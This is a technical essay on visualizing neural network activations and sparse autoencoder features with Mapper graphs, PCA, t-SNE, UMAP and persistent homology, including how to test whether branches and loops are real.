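*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that starts from a list of words instead of drawing every feature at once. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and the other has 1,683 academic topics. The features come from Gemma-2-2B, a decoder-only model with 26 layers, and number about 65,000 per layer.

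The tool builds its graph for one layer as follows:

1. Compare each concept with the automatic text explanation of every feature, and keep the features whose similarity score is above 0.5.
2. Measure the cosine distance between the directions of the features that remain.
3. Choose a radius with the elbow rule and run Ball Mapper.
4. If any ball holds more than five features, shrink the radius by 10% and try again until none does.

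The tool shows the same features beside the graph on a flat map made with UMAP, which can misrepresent which points are neighbours. Users can place each graph node at the average map position of its features or switch to a force-directed layout. Selecting a category highlights it in both views. In one example, two features related to music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space. The graph puts them in the same node, but UMAP distorts how close they are.

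Features for food and electronic devices are mixed together in early layers and more separate in deep ones. One node contains features for sugar, honey and bee, which links food to animals. A search for "fox" keeps finding features about Fox News, with a feature about wolves as the nearest neighbour. A feature's direction can apparently reflect the ordinary sense of a word even when its explanation mentions only a name.

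The tool selects features by text but builds the graph from their directions, so food features need not cluster. The examples are therefore more informative than a graph sliced by class labels. Gaps between categories are weaker evidence, because the tool removes any feature that matches no concept on the list.

The limit of five features per node also affects comparisons between layers, because the radius goes through more rounds of shrinking in a layer with crowded features than in one with spread-out features. Ten rounds reduce it to 35% of its starting value. Yan and colleagues report several small clusters in the middle layers where UMAP shows two large ones, and attribute them to more specialised features, but a smaller radius could also produce them.

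The evaluation consists of examples the researchers chose, with no user study and no measured comparison with UMAP alone. One aim was to check whether features with similar directions have similar meanings. The researchers could have measured this by correlating similarity of direction with similarity of meaning over all pairs of features, though the result would still depend on the automatic explanations, whose reliability they name as a key limitation.

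### Do neighbouring features work together?

Two features can have similar directions without ever being active together. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might point in nearly the same direction, but a single token is rarely both. A feature for French text and one for questions could have perpendicular directions but often be active together.

Similar feature directions d₁ and d₂ suggest similar effects on later layers. A later neuron with weights w receives w·d₁ from one unit of the first feature and w·d₂ from one unit of the second. Over many neurons with randomly oriented weights, the correlation between these contributions equals the cosine similarity of d₁ and d₂. But trained weights are not random, so a neuron could respond mainly to the small difference between the two directions.

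Measuring closeness by correlation and by direction gives different graphs of the same features. Hansen says that the graphs in the first LessWrong post used correlations between features across a body of text, while his code uses the features' directions. The post raises the question of how the two measures are related and notes that features with dissimilar directions can often be active together. Building both graphs with the same settings and counting the pairs of features that share a node in each would give a first answer for GPT-2 small.

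Neither graph shows whether one feature influences another. BluelightAI's *Mapping Concept Evolution* (2026) tries to show this for two small Qwen3 models. Its 573,000 features come from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs and reconstruct the outputs of a model's layers. The researchers pick a group of two to five features that are often active together, then search earlier layers for the features with the strongest positive connections to it. They calculate these connections, called virtual weights, from the learned weights.

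Starting from features for software exceptions in layer 12, the search leads back to features for "fixing" problems in layer 11, checking results in layer 10 and the severity of illnesses in layer 9. The company interprets this as the development of a concept. But a search through so many features will always return some strongest connection, and a strong virtual weight has no effect on text where the earlier feature is inactive. The severity features, for example, may be inactive when the model reads Java code. Switching them off on such code and measuring the change in the exception features would show whether they contribute there.

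*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares methods of grouping features on two closely related circuits that a model uses to recall capital cities. Groups based on how features respond to a series of prompts that vary one concept at a time scored better on interpretability measures than groups based on geometric clustering. Two such similar circuits are limited evidence, and the author claims only medium confidence, but the result suggests that geometric closeness can miss some of what makes features work as a group.

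## What Mapper shows that PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can miss

Researchers usually plot activation vectors with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, which give each vector a position in two dimensions. This unavoidably distorts some of the distances between vectors. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance apart, so a plot of ten equally different classes must show some pairs closer together than others. The three methods distort the data in different ways, and Mapper introduces other distortions.

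### What each method keeps

PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance. If μ is the average vector and u₁ and u₂ are the first two principal directions, PCA draws a vector x at the position

(u₁·(x − μ), u₂·(x − μ))

A PCA plot projects activations onto two directions, which can shorten the distance between two vectors but never lengthen it. Two points that are 5 units apart on the plot are at least 5 units apart in the original space, so a gap on the plot is a real gap. But points that are close together on the plot may differ in the directions that PCA dropped. If a layer had 512 directions with equal variance, the plot would keep only 0.4% of the variance.

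t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, mainly keeps near neighbours. For each vector xᵢ, it gives every other vector xⱼ a share of attention that falls with distance:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − x_k‖²/2σᵢ²), summed over all k other than i

The program chooses each σᵢ so that every vector has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the result to get one number pᵢⱼ per pair. On the page, it computes similar numbers qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance), and moves the points to reduce

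Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

Distant pairs have pᵢⱼ close to zero and add almost nothing to this sum, so the distance between two groups in the plot may have little to do with the distance between their activations.

UMAP starts by connecting each vector to its nearest neighbours in the original space. It then pulls connected points together in the plot and pushes other points apart, so it too shows near neighbours most reliably.

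### Overlaid branches, cut loops and false gaps

Two branches can overlap in a PCA plot. Suppose each point has three coordinates. The first runs from −10 to 10, and the second varies independently from −3 to 3. The third is zero until the first passes 0, then rises steadily to 1 on one branch and falls steadily to −1 on the other. The variances of the three coordinates are about 33, 3 and 0.17, so a two-dimensional PCA plot shows only the first two, and the points fill a solid rectangle.

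Mapper can recover this branch even with the first principal component as its filter, because it clusters the points in all three dimensions. With dense sampling, ten intervals, 30% overlap and ε = 0.5, the graph is a chain of seven nodes that forks into two arms of three nodes each. With only three coordinates, an analyst would soon plot the third principal direction and see the fork there too, but 512 directions give 130,816 pairs to plot.

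A plot can lose a loop when it has too few dimensions for the shape. Drawing the 12-point circle on a line requires either folding it, which puts opposite sides together, or cutting it, which puts two neighbours at opposite ends. The cut version keeps 11 of the 12 neighbouring pairs side by side, so it scores well on neighbour preservation even though the loop is gone. Similarly, a flat drawing of a doughnut's surface must fold the surface or cut through at least one of its two loops. Mapper with a single filter also misses one of these loops, as described earlier, but two filters can recover both.

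False gaps can appear even when the data are already two-dimensional. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) drew 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in the plane and ran t-SNE with perplexities of 5 and 50. t-SNE pushed points from the overlap toward the edges of two tight clusters. It also broke the data into small fragments, and this fragmentation gets worse at low perplexity.

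To find the cause, they added one new point, held all the others still and moved the new point gradually from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. As it moves, its best position on the page can jump from one cluster to the other. PCA has no such jumps, because a small change in the vector moves the drawn point only slightly. Liu and colleagues trace similar artefacts in UMAP to the same kind of discontinuity.

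The problem matters for activation vectors because the inputs that connect two groups are often interesting. When Liu and colleagues applied t-SNE to ResNet-18 vectors for CIFAR-10 images, t-SNE placed some images of ambiguous class inside well-separated clusters. A Mapper graph could show such images as a node between two arms, if DBSCAN doesn't discard them as noise.

### How far a t-SNE plot can mislead

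Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) showed in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters in the data. Readers of a t-SNE plot need the converse, that clusters in the plot come from well-separated clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that this inference can fail.

Their argument is that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose points are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 10 apart between them. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The silhouette score, which compares the two kinds of distance and has a maximum of 1, falls from 0.9 to about 0.005, but t-SNE can still draw the same two clean clusters.

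Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 single cells. The impostor's clusters were far less separated than the original's, but the two t-SNE plots were hard to tell apart. In another experiment, they started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes of this size produced very different plots.

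These examples were constructed deliberately, so they show what can happen, not how often it does. The same is true of their demonstration that adding one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters can destroy the two clusters in the plot. When Liu and colleagues deleted single points from ordinary data sets, the layout changed little, by about 4% for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

Independent noise in hundreds of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. This shift doesn't affect t-SNE, but it makes ε harder to choose for DBSCAN. In the two-cluster example, any ε between 1 and 10 separates the original clusters, but after the constant is added, ε has to fall between 100.0 and 100.5. Mapper with DBSCAN could therefore easily miss a division that t-SNE shows clearly.

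### Legs and faces in InceptionV1

The branch between legs and faces in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is the best-known case in which Mapper appears to show something the plots miss. Rathore and colleagues found it in a graph of 300,000 vectors, using the norm as the filter, 70 intervals, 30% overlap and an ε of 1,330.

The branching node holds 381 vectors, and its three most common classes are rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig. The photographs connect these seemingly unrelated labels. The rugby players and elephants have both legs and faces, and the pictures of wigs include human faces. Along one arm, the common classes are horses and dog breeds, and the activation images resemble an animal's leg. Along the other, the photographs contain people, mostly in close-up, although the class names don't suggest faces.

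Rathore and colleagues then marked the vectors from the branch on a t-SNE plot and a UMAP plot of the same layer. They used a perplexity of 50 for t-SNE, following the activation atlas, and 20 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.01 for UMAP. In both plots, the marked vectors are scattered across the whole plot, with no visible fork.

They also made three plots with PCA:

| Vectors given to PCA | What the plot shows |
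|---|---|
| Only those in the branch | Legs and faces along two distinct directions |
| All 300,000 in the layer | No branches or clusters |
| About 86,000 in a box around the branch | Branch vectors in clusters separable from their neighbours |

The PCA plot of all 300,000 vectors is weak evidence against the branch. The 381 vectors in the branching node are 0.13% of the layer, so they hardly influence which directions PCA chooses. They could divide cleanly without the division being visible in the plot.

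The scatter in t-SNE and UMAP is harder to explain. Both methods are designed to keep near neighbours together, so vectors from one cluster should land in a few places. The plots may have separated vectors that are real neighbours. Alternatively, the vectors in a node may not be especially close to one another, because DBSCAN can link distant vectors through many hops, each up to 1,330 long.

An analyst could settle this by finding each branch vector's 20 nearest neighbours among all the original vectors in the layer and counting how many are also in the branch. A high share would mean that the plots distorted the neighbourhoods, and a share near zero would make the branch itself doubtful. Marking legs and faces in different colours would also help. Rathore and colleagues marked the whole branch in orange, so their plots can't show whether the two arms occupy different areas.

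### Would the selected points look separate anyway?

Rathore and colleagues conclude from the plot with 86,000 neighbours that the branch "is not spurious". Whether that follows depends on the kind of error the plot is meant to rule out.

Mapper put the leg vectors and face vectors in different arms because DBSCAN found a gap between them, so a plot of only those vectors is likely to show two groups. Because the plot leaves out whatever lies between the arms, it can't show whether the full cloud is V-shaped or only the selection is.

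Adding the neighbours back is a better test, since vectors between the arms could fill the gap. PCA also can't create a gap, so visible space around the branch is real for the vectors in that plot. This is decent evidence that the software didn't create the separation. But the plot reuses the same 300,000 vectors, and DBSCAN had already selected clusters with space around them, so the plot can't show whether more images would fill the space.

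The 86,000 "neighbours" may not be very close either. They make up 29% of the layer. Vectors in layer 4c have 512 entries, and if the box follows the coordinate axes, it contains every vector whose entries all fall within the range seen in the branch. For n randomly chosen vectors with independent entries, the expected share of the layer inside such a box is about

((n − 1)/(n + 1))^512

With n = 800, that is 28%, or about 83,000 vectors. The number would be higher for real activations because they are correlated. A box around a few hundred unrelated vectors could therefore contain a similar share of the layer, so comparing with the nearest few thousand vectors would be a stricter test.

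An independent check needs images that weren't used to find the branch. ImageNet has many more per class than the 300 the study used. The analyst would fix the norm range and the average leg and face vectors in advance, then project the new vectors in that range onto the line between the two averages. If the branch is real, few of them should fall midway between the averages at high norms, and more should near the fork.

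The analyst has to test for this gap rather than compare the two ends. Assigning each new vector to the nearer arm produces groups that differ even when the cloud is one smooth blob. For example, the two halves of a single bell curve have averages 1.6 standard deviations apart, with no gap between them.

The interpretation needs a separate check. People who haven't seen the graph could mark each new patch as showing a leg, a face, both or neither. If Rathore and colleagues are right, patches showing both should gather near the fork. Their account would be weaker if the photographs contained both but the individual patches didn't. A separate statistical question is how likely a search through many graphs is to turn up such a branch by chance.

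### What the other methods show that Mapper misses

Mapper also compresses the data through its filter, so if the filter is the norm, it misses a loop whose vectors all have the same length. As in a UMAP plot, the distance between two groups in the drawing may not reflect how far apart they are in the data.

The claim that UMAP discards structure applies mainly to its final picture, because UMAP builds its neighbour graph from distances in the original space, before any projection. Rathore and colleagues argue that this graph preserves connections only within local patches and doesn't capture loops or branches. That seems too strong, since connecting each point on the 12-point circle to its two nearest neighbours gives a ring with 12 nodes, 12 edges and one loop, regardless of which filter Mapper would use.

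The main difficulty with UMAP's neighbour graph is reading it at full size. With 300,000 vectors and 20 neighbours each, it has between 3 and 6 million edges and, by the loop formula, at least 2.7 million loops, nearly all of them tiny. Mapper instead reduces the data to a graph a person can inspect. An analyst who has found a branch with Mapper could still test it on that neighbour graph, by removing the vectors near the fork and checking whether any short route still connects legs to faces.

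Persistent homology is better suited to loops because it needs no filter and no single ε. It raises a distance threshold from zero, connects points closer than the threshold, and fills in a triangle once all three of its corners are connected. It records the threshold at which each loop appears and the one at which triangles fill it. For the 12-point circle, the loop appears at 0.52, when neighbours connect, and vanishes at 1.73. Moving the circle toward or away from the origin doesn't change either number. A loop that lasts over such a wide range is unlikely to depend on one particular setting.

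However, persistent homology produces a list of ranges rather than a map of the data. A program can usually supply an example of a loop, but many other routes around the same hole are equally valid. Persistent homology also doesn't detect branches, so it would not have led Rathore and colleagues to look at rugby players.

### The circle of weekdays

The most closely studied loops in language models were found using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and PCA, without Mapper. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features whose directions had high cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activation vectors from those features alone and plotted the result with PCA. In GPT-2, the plots showed rings of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, they showed rings of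 weekdays and months.

Isolating one group of features is important because these rings would probably be invisible in a plot of all the vectors. Even within that group, the ring usually appeared in the second and third principal directions. The first direction tracked intensity, which also set the ring's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

Mapper with the usual norm filter would probably miss this loop. If the norm follows intensity, each slice cuts straight across the cone. A large ε then joins the days into one cluster per slice and gives a chain, while a smaller ε gives seven arms that meet near the tip, and neither graph has a loop. A filter that runs across the ring, such as the second principal direction, could show the loop.

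Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only eight correctly, about the seven expected from guessing. A model can therefore have a clear circle without being able to use it for weekday arithmetic.

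In Mistral and Llama, the researchers changed a day's position on the circle to another day's and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. No Mapper study described here includes a comparable test of a loop in activations.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for the days of the week in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activation along the curve took the model's answer through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. Distance along the curve also correlated at 0.99 with the corresponding distance between the model's answers, compared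 with 0.89 for straight-line distance. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

But the circle doesn't seem to do the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model also uses for ordinary sums. At the position where the model gives its answer, a circle becomes reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the earlier interventions if the circle represents the month or day in the prompt and another mechanism does the sum.

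### Is the weekday ring continuous?

A ring can also make the positions between its points look meaningful when they aren't. Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" moves the vector toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran a similar test with clock times. The shifts were real but at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

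They also asked Llama 3.1 8B what hour a train leaves and moved the day's vector halfway toward the next day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early phrases, changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the vector around the ring in layer 2, the model's later activity changed little near each day and quickly between days. The smooth change that Wurgaft and colleagues saw occurs when the intervention is close to the output.

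Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring behaves like seven separate states. They studied only one ring, and days of the week are especially likely to form separate states, so colours or sizes might behave differently.

Neither Mapper nor persistent homology could have settled this question. In persistent homology, seven points at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1 produce a loop that appears at a threshold of 0.87 and lasts until 1.95, even though no points lie between the corners. Mapper can also draw these points as a ring if ε is above 0.87.

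Ordinary text can also make the gaps between days look filled. In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the vectors for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Gupta and colleagues then put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The text before the weekday had been shifting all seven vectors together. A Mapper graph of the raw vectors could easily connect neighbouring days because of this shared shift, and an analyst might mistake the connections for intermediate times.

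### Choosing and combining the methods

| Question | Method to start with | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| What varies most across the layer? | PCA | Small groups that differ in later directions |
| Which inputs resemble a given input? | UMAP or t-SNE | Nearest neighbours in the original space |
| Does a group divide as some quantity changes? | Mapper | Other filters, covers and values of ε |
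| Is there a loop at any scale? | Persistent homology | Which inputs lie around it |
| Does the model use the structure? | Intervention | Equally large changes in other directions |

PCA is a sensible first step because it is fast, has few settings and can't create gaps. UMAP and t-SNE are convenient for browsing. Colouring their plots by Mapper node is an easy way to find where they differ from the Mapper graph, and distances between the original activations can then show which is wrong.

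If the graph suggests a branch, PCA can test it using the vectors the graph places there, provided that the axes are computed from one set of images and the plotted vectors come from another. If the graph suggests a loop, persistent homology can measure the range of scales over which it persists, and PCA on the vectors around it may reveal a plane in which it looks round. A coordinate in that plane is then a better Mapper filter than the vector norm.

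Sparse autoencoders can help when many unrelated structures share a layer, because an analyst can isolate one group of features before drawing the layer. A ring may be spread over several features, so the analyst must also choose which group to isolate. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines this for the months of the year by marking which feature, or group of features, contributes most at each point of the ring. Once the analyst has a plane and the order of inputs around it, they can move a vector from one position to another and watch the output, which gives evidence that no drawing of the layer can provide.

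## Testing whether a branch or loop is real

Suppose the Mapper graph of a layer splits into two arms. The split may come from the settings and disappear under another reasonable cover or radius. It may come from a gap in the sampled vectors that fills in when the analyst collects more inputs. Or it may be a lasting part of how the layer arranges its inputs but have no effect on the network's output. To rule these out, an analyst needs to rebuild the graph from the same vectors with other settings, collect vectors from new inputs, and change the activations to see whether the output changes. Theorems about Mapper address settings and sampling, but some of their assumptions are hard to check for a neural network.

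### Features that a cover can lose

Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, worked out which branches and loops of a Reeb graph also appear in the Mapper graph. Their analysis uses a continuous shape and its exact connected pieces, so it involves no sampling or DBSCAN. They plot each branch or loop as a point in a diagram, with the two ends of the range of filter values it covers as coordinates. The cover determines regions of the diagram called staircases, and the Mapper graph keeps only the features whose points fall outside them.

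With overlaps below 50%, a cover can therefore hide a branch or loop of a continuous shape but can't create one. A false loop at 30% overlap must come from the finite sample or the clustering, like the ring described earlier around a thinly sampled patch.

Branches are easier to detect than loops, which are guaranteed to appear only if their span exceeds (2 − p)l. When two arms run toward higher filter values, they appear as separate chains if some interval starts above the fork and below the tip of the shorter arm, because the slice of data in that interval contains both arms but not the fork. Intervals start every (1 − p)l, which is every 1.4% of the filter range for 70 intervals with 30% overlap. In the middle of the range, an arm that covers 1% of it therefore appears for only about 70% of the possible positions of the intervals. An arm that covers more than one interval length l, here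 about 2%, appears wherever the intervals start. Shifting all the intervals by a fraction of their spacing is an easy way to find branches that appear only for some interval positions.

Carrière and Oudot also bound how much the features can change when the filter, the shape or the cover changes slightly. They measure the change with a version of the bottleneck distance, which pairs features of the same kind in two diagrams. In the ordinary version, each pair is assigned the larger of the shifts in its two ends, and each unpaired feature is assigned half its span. The distance is the largest of these values under the pairing that makes that largest value as small as possible. For example, if one graph has a loop from norm 10 to norm 14 and the other has one from 11 to 14.5, the distance is 1. If the second graph has no loop, the distance is 2.

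The diagram lists the features but not how they connect, so two graphs can be at distance zero even if a side branch splits off from the leg arm in one and the face arm in the other.

### What the theorems assume about the sample

Munch and Wang's convergence proof covers several filters at once, but it describes what happens as the intervals shrink to zero, so it doesn't give the error for a graph with 70 intervals. Carrière and Oudot restrict themselves to one filter and can make claims about a particular cover.

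Carrière and colleagues extended this work to finite samples. They bounded the bottleneck distance between a sample's Mapper graph and the Reeb graph of the underlying shape. They also showed that, with the settings their rule selects, Mapper is an optimal estimator, which means roughly that no other method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster as the sample grows.

They also provide confidence regions for individual loops and branches. Suppose that, with 95% confidence, the two graphs are at most η apart. Any loop in the Mapper graph with a span above 2η must then have a counterpart in the Reeb graph, because leaving it unpaired would put the graphs more than η apart. A reader of *TopoAct* would want a statement like this about the loop of dog and fox parts, but it depends on several assumptions.

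| Assumption | Meaning | Activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, compact shape | The vectors lie on a bounded surface without corners | A layer that uses max(0, z) can introduce corners |
| Morse-type filter | Pieces appear, split, merge or end at finitely many filter values | Plausible for the norm, but hard to check |
| (a, b)-standard sampling | A ball of radius r around any point of the shape holds at least a share a·r^b of the probability, up to 1 | a and b are unknown, and rare inputs may leave some regions very thin |
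| Large enough sample | Every point of the shape has a sampled vector nearby | Unknown, even for 300,000 vectors |
| Simple clustering | The program joins all points within a distance δ | The activation studies use DBSCAN or HDBSCAN |

Rathore and colleagues assumed that the activation space is compact but could not verify either of the sampling assumptions. To check the sample for gaps, they would need to know the shape of the space, but the activation vectors are the only evidence of that shape. An empty region may be a real hole in the space, or it may correspond to a kind of image that the data set rarely contains.

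The number b acts like the dimension of the shape. If b is 10, halving the largest gap between the shape and the sample takes more than 1,000 times as many vectors, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Moving from 300,000 to a million vectors would narrow this gap by only about 10%.

Brown, Bobrowski, Munch and Wang proved in 2020 that two Mapper graphs are close if their point clouds come from the same probability density, again under conditions on the sampling. Rathore and colleagues say that a large gap remains between this theory and practice. It is still useful to draw a second sample and compare the graphs, as the theorem suggests.

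### A procedure for one branch

For example, an analyst could test the branch between legs and faces in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as follows.

1. Before building any graph, set aside part of the images. Explore with the rest.
2. Once a branch looks interesting, list the vectors in each arm and at the fork. Write down a rule for recognising the branch in another graph. For instance, at least 80% of each arm's vectors must lie in separate chains, and both chains must connect to a node that holds most of the fork's vectors.
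3. Rebuild the graph over a grid of n, p and ε, with a few shifts of the intervals, and record where the branch returns.
4. Rebuild it from random halves of the exploration images, then from new grid positions in the same images. Choose ε again each time, because fewer vectors lie farther apart.
5. Train the network again from other random weights and run the same images through it.
6. Run the whole search on artificial clouds that have no branch.
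7. Test the branch once on the images set aside, with every choice fixed in advance.
8. Adjust the result for the number of branches inspected.

The recognition rule has to suit the comparison. Two networks number their neurons differently, so the analyst can't compare their vectors entry by entry but can still compare the lists of images. If the images are new, the lists can't be compared, but the analyst can assign each vector to the arm with the closer average.

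Five values of n, three of p and five of ε give 75 graphs. At 15 to 30 minutes each, they would take 19 to 38 hours on the kind of server used for *TopoAct*. Adding many unsuitable settings to the grid would lower the share of graphs that contain the branch, so that share is not the probability that the branch is real. The settings that produce the branch are more informative. A real branch should appear throughout a continuous block of settings and disappear at the block's edges for understandable reasons, such as a radius larger than the gap between the arms.

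A real feature can also fail to show up correctly under many settings. The 12-point circle has a loop, but only one of the seven settings tried earlier gave the right count.

Random halves are better for resampling than the usual bootstrap, which draws vectors with replacement. DBSCAN counts the resulting duplicates toward minPts, so an isolated vector drawn five times could form a cluster by itself. If the cloud has several vectors per image, the analyst should keep or drop all of an image's vectors together. Two random halves share about half their images, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples. ImageNet has enough unused images for at least one separate sample.

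Unlike the other steps, retraining tests whether a branch recurs in other networks. A branch that is missing from a second network may still be a real part of the first. If it recurs in most networks, the task, the data or the network's design probably explains it.

The final test on new images could use the projection described for the leg–face branch. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from having a single peak, would quantify the gap between the arms.

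### Clouds with no branch

Artificial clouds, or null models, show how often Mapper produces a convincing branch when there is none. The simplest null model that matches the norms keeps each vector's length and gives it a random direction, but this can be a poor test. In 512 dimensions, two vectors of length r with random directions are almost always about 1.41r apart. No group of vectors is then much denser than any other, and DBSCAN may discard nearly all of them at the original ε. The graph would have no branches, regardless of the structure of the real data.

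A better null model draws vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the layer, which preserves the directions in which the cloud is wide or narrow. The analyst can then rescale the artificial vectors to match the norms of the real ones, although this changes the covariance somewhat. The analyst should apply the same elbow rule to the real and artificial clouds, and DBSCAN should keep a similar share of the vectors in each.

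The same idea can test the gap between two arms. Suppose the arms lie 3 units on either side of a midpoint, and each has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. The matching normal distribution has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, and it is densest at the midpoint, where the real cloud is nearly empty. If Mapper splits a cloud sampled from this distribution as often as it splits the real one, the split is not evidence of a gap.

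To summarise the comparison, give each branch a score, such as the range of filter values that its shorter arm covers. If B artificial clouds produce k scores at least as high as the real one, then

p = (1 + k)/(1 + B)

If four of the 99 clouds have such scores, p = 0.05. Processing 99 clouds for one layer and one group of settings would take 25 to 50 hours at the speeds reported for *TopoAct*.

A low p-value only rules out the null model that was tested. Ten unconnected clusters would also differ from a normal distribution, although they have no branches. A useful second control is to pass the same images through an untrained network. If the branch appears there too, it comes from the images or the architecture rather than from training.

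### Confirmation bias and the size of the search

Rathore and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, where users tune a graph until it shows what they hoped for. They think only automatic tuning can resolve this, and automatic tuning remains an open problem.

Automatic tuning would help only partly, because the analyst would still choose the layer, the filter and the sampling rule, and decide which branches to name. Setting some images aside for testing guards against bias from all of these choices, even if a person tuned the graph by hand, because nobody can adjust the analysis to suit images they haven't seen.

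Even an honest search is more likely to turn up a false branch when it covers more places. If chance produces a convincing branch at 1% of places, and the places are independent, a person who inspects 200 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 200, which gives 0.00025. Reaching a p-value that low would take at least 3,999 artificial clouds, or about six weeks of computing at 15 minutes each.

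A quicker method is to record only the highest branch score in each artificial graph and compare the real branch's score with those. Each artificial cloud goes through the same search as the real one, so the comparison accounts for the number of branches inspected. If the analyst looked at several layers or settings, the recorded score should be the highest across all of them.

This still doesn't correct for choosing branches by their meaning, because an artificial vector has no photograph to interpret. An analyst could address that by describing every branch above a fixed score, or a random selection, and reporting how many have no clear meaning. The leg–face branch would be more impressive if nine of the ten largest branches in the layer were equally easy to interpret than if it were the only interpretable branch out of fifty.

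### What the activation studies checked

The published studies carried out parts of this procedure, usually for the graph as a whole.

| Study | What they varied | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues, InceptionV1 | Three overlaps and two choices of ε | Whether each named branch or loop returns in the other graphs of its layer |
| Purvine and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Sampling rules and noise in the images | Whether individual arms return with other covers or training runs |
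| Alvarado and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Three ways of choosing the cover | How closely the graphs match, beyond a comparison by eye |
| Yan and colleagues, BERT | 20, 50 and 80 intervals | How often a given path or component returns |
| Rair and colleagues, RoBERTa | Filters, including two random directions | Whether the components survive other covers |

None of these studies reports a comparison with artificial point clouds that have no branch. Rathore and colleagues say further analysis is needed to determine how stable their results are when the images and vectors change. They also call some clusters in BERT "noisy, yet stable" but give no measure of stability.

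The verification agent in Explainable Mapper changes sentences and checks the explanation, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### The experiment with 100 networks

Purvine and colleagues come closest to a test across training runs, using the 100 ResNet-18 networks mentioned earlier. For each layer, they plotted the persistent homology results as a persistence diagram, with one point for each component or loop. They compared diagrams using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the points of both diagrams onto lines at many angles and measures how far the projected points must move to match.

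One list contained the distances from layer 9 of a reference network, A, to each of A's layers. A second list contained the distances from A's layer 9 to each layer of another network, B. The correlation between the two lists averaged about 0.907 over the 99 choices of B. Repeating this for every layer of A gave an average of about 0.910.

They conclude from this that the topological structures in the clouds behind their Mapper graphs don't depend on the training run. But the experiment used different vectors than the graphs did, and its method misses branches, so it can't show that the arms recur.

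The correlation measures whether two lists rise and fall together, so the distances 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with 11, 12 and 13. The result therefore shows that the layers of different networks relate to one another in a similar pattern, but the diagrams may still differ. Even two identical diagrams can come from a loop through dogs in one network and a loop through ships in the other, because a diagram doesn't record which inputs form a loop.

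The same researchers also tested how sensitive the distance between diagrams is to changes in a layer. They deleted principal components from the layer's cloud and measured how far its diagram moved, counting a change as detectable only if it exceeded the average distance between the same layer in different networks. How much they could delete before the change became detectable depended heavily on the layer's depth, and they report that the distance fails the sensitivity test. Some of the agreement between networks may therefore arise because the distance misses differences.

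An analyst could build Mapper graphs for 20 of the networks, using the same images and sampling rule. For each pair of classes, such as cars and trucks, the analyst could then count the networks in which the two classes' arms share a stem.

### A distance between Mapper graphs

Counting how often a branch reappears requires a rule for recognizing it. A distance between whole graphs would let researchers compare many graphs without one. *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations* (Zhou, Jenne and colleagues, 2023) defines such a distance using optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move weight from one arrangement to another.

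Suppose two graphs use the same inputs, for example the same images at two layers. Let ω(x, y) be 1 if input x belongs to cluster y and 0 otherwise. The cost of matching cluster y in one graph with cluster y′ in the other is

c(y, y′) = Σ (ω(x, y) − ω′(x, y′))², summed over all inputs x

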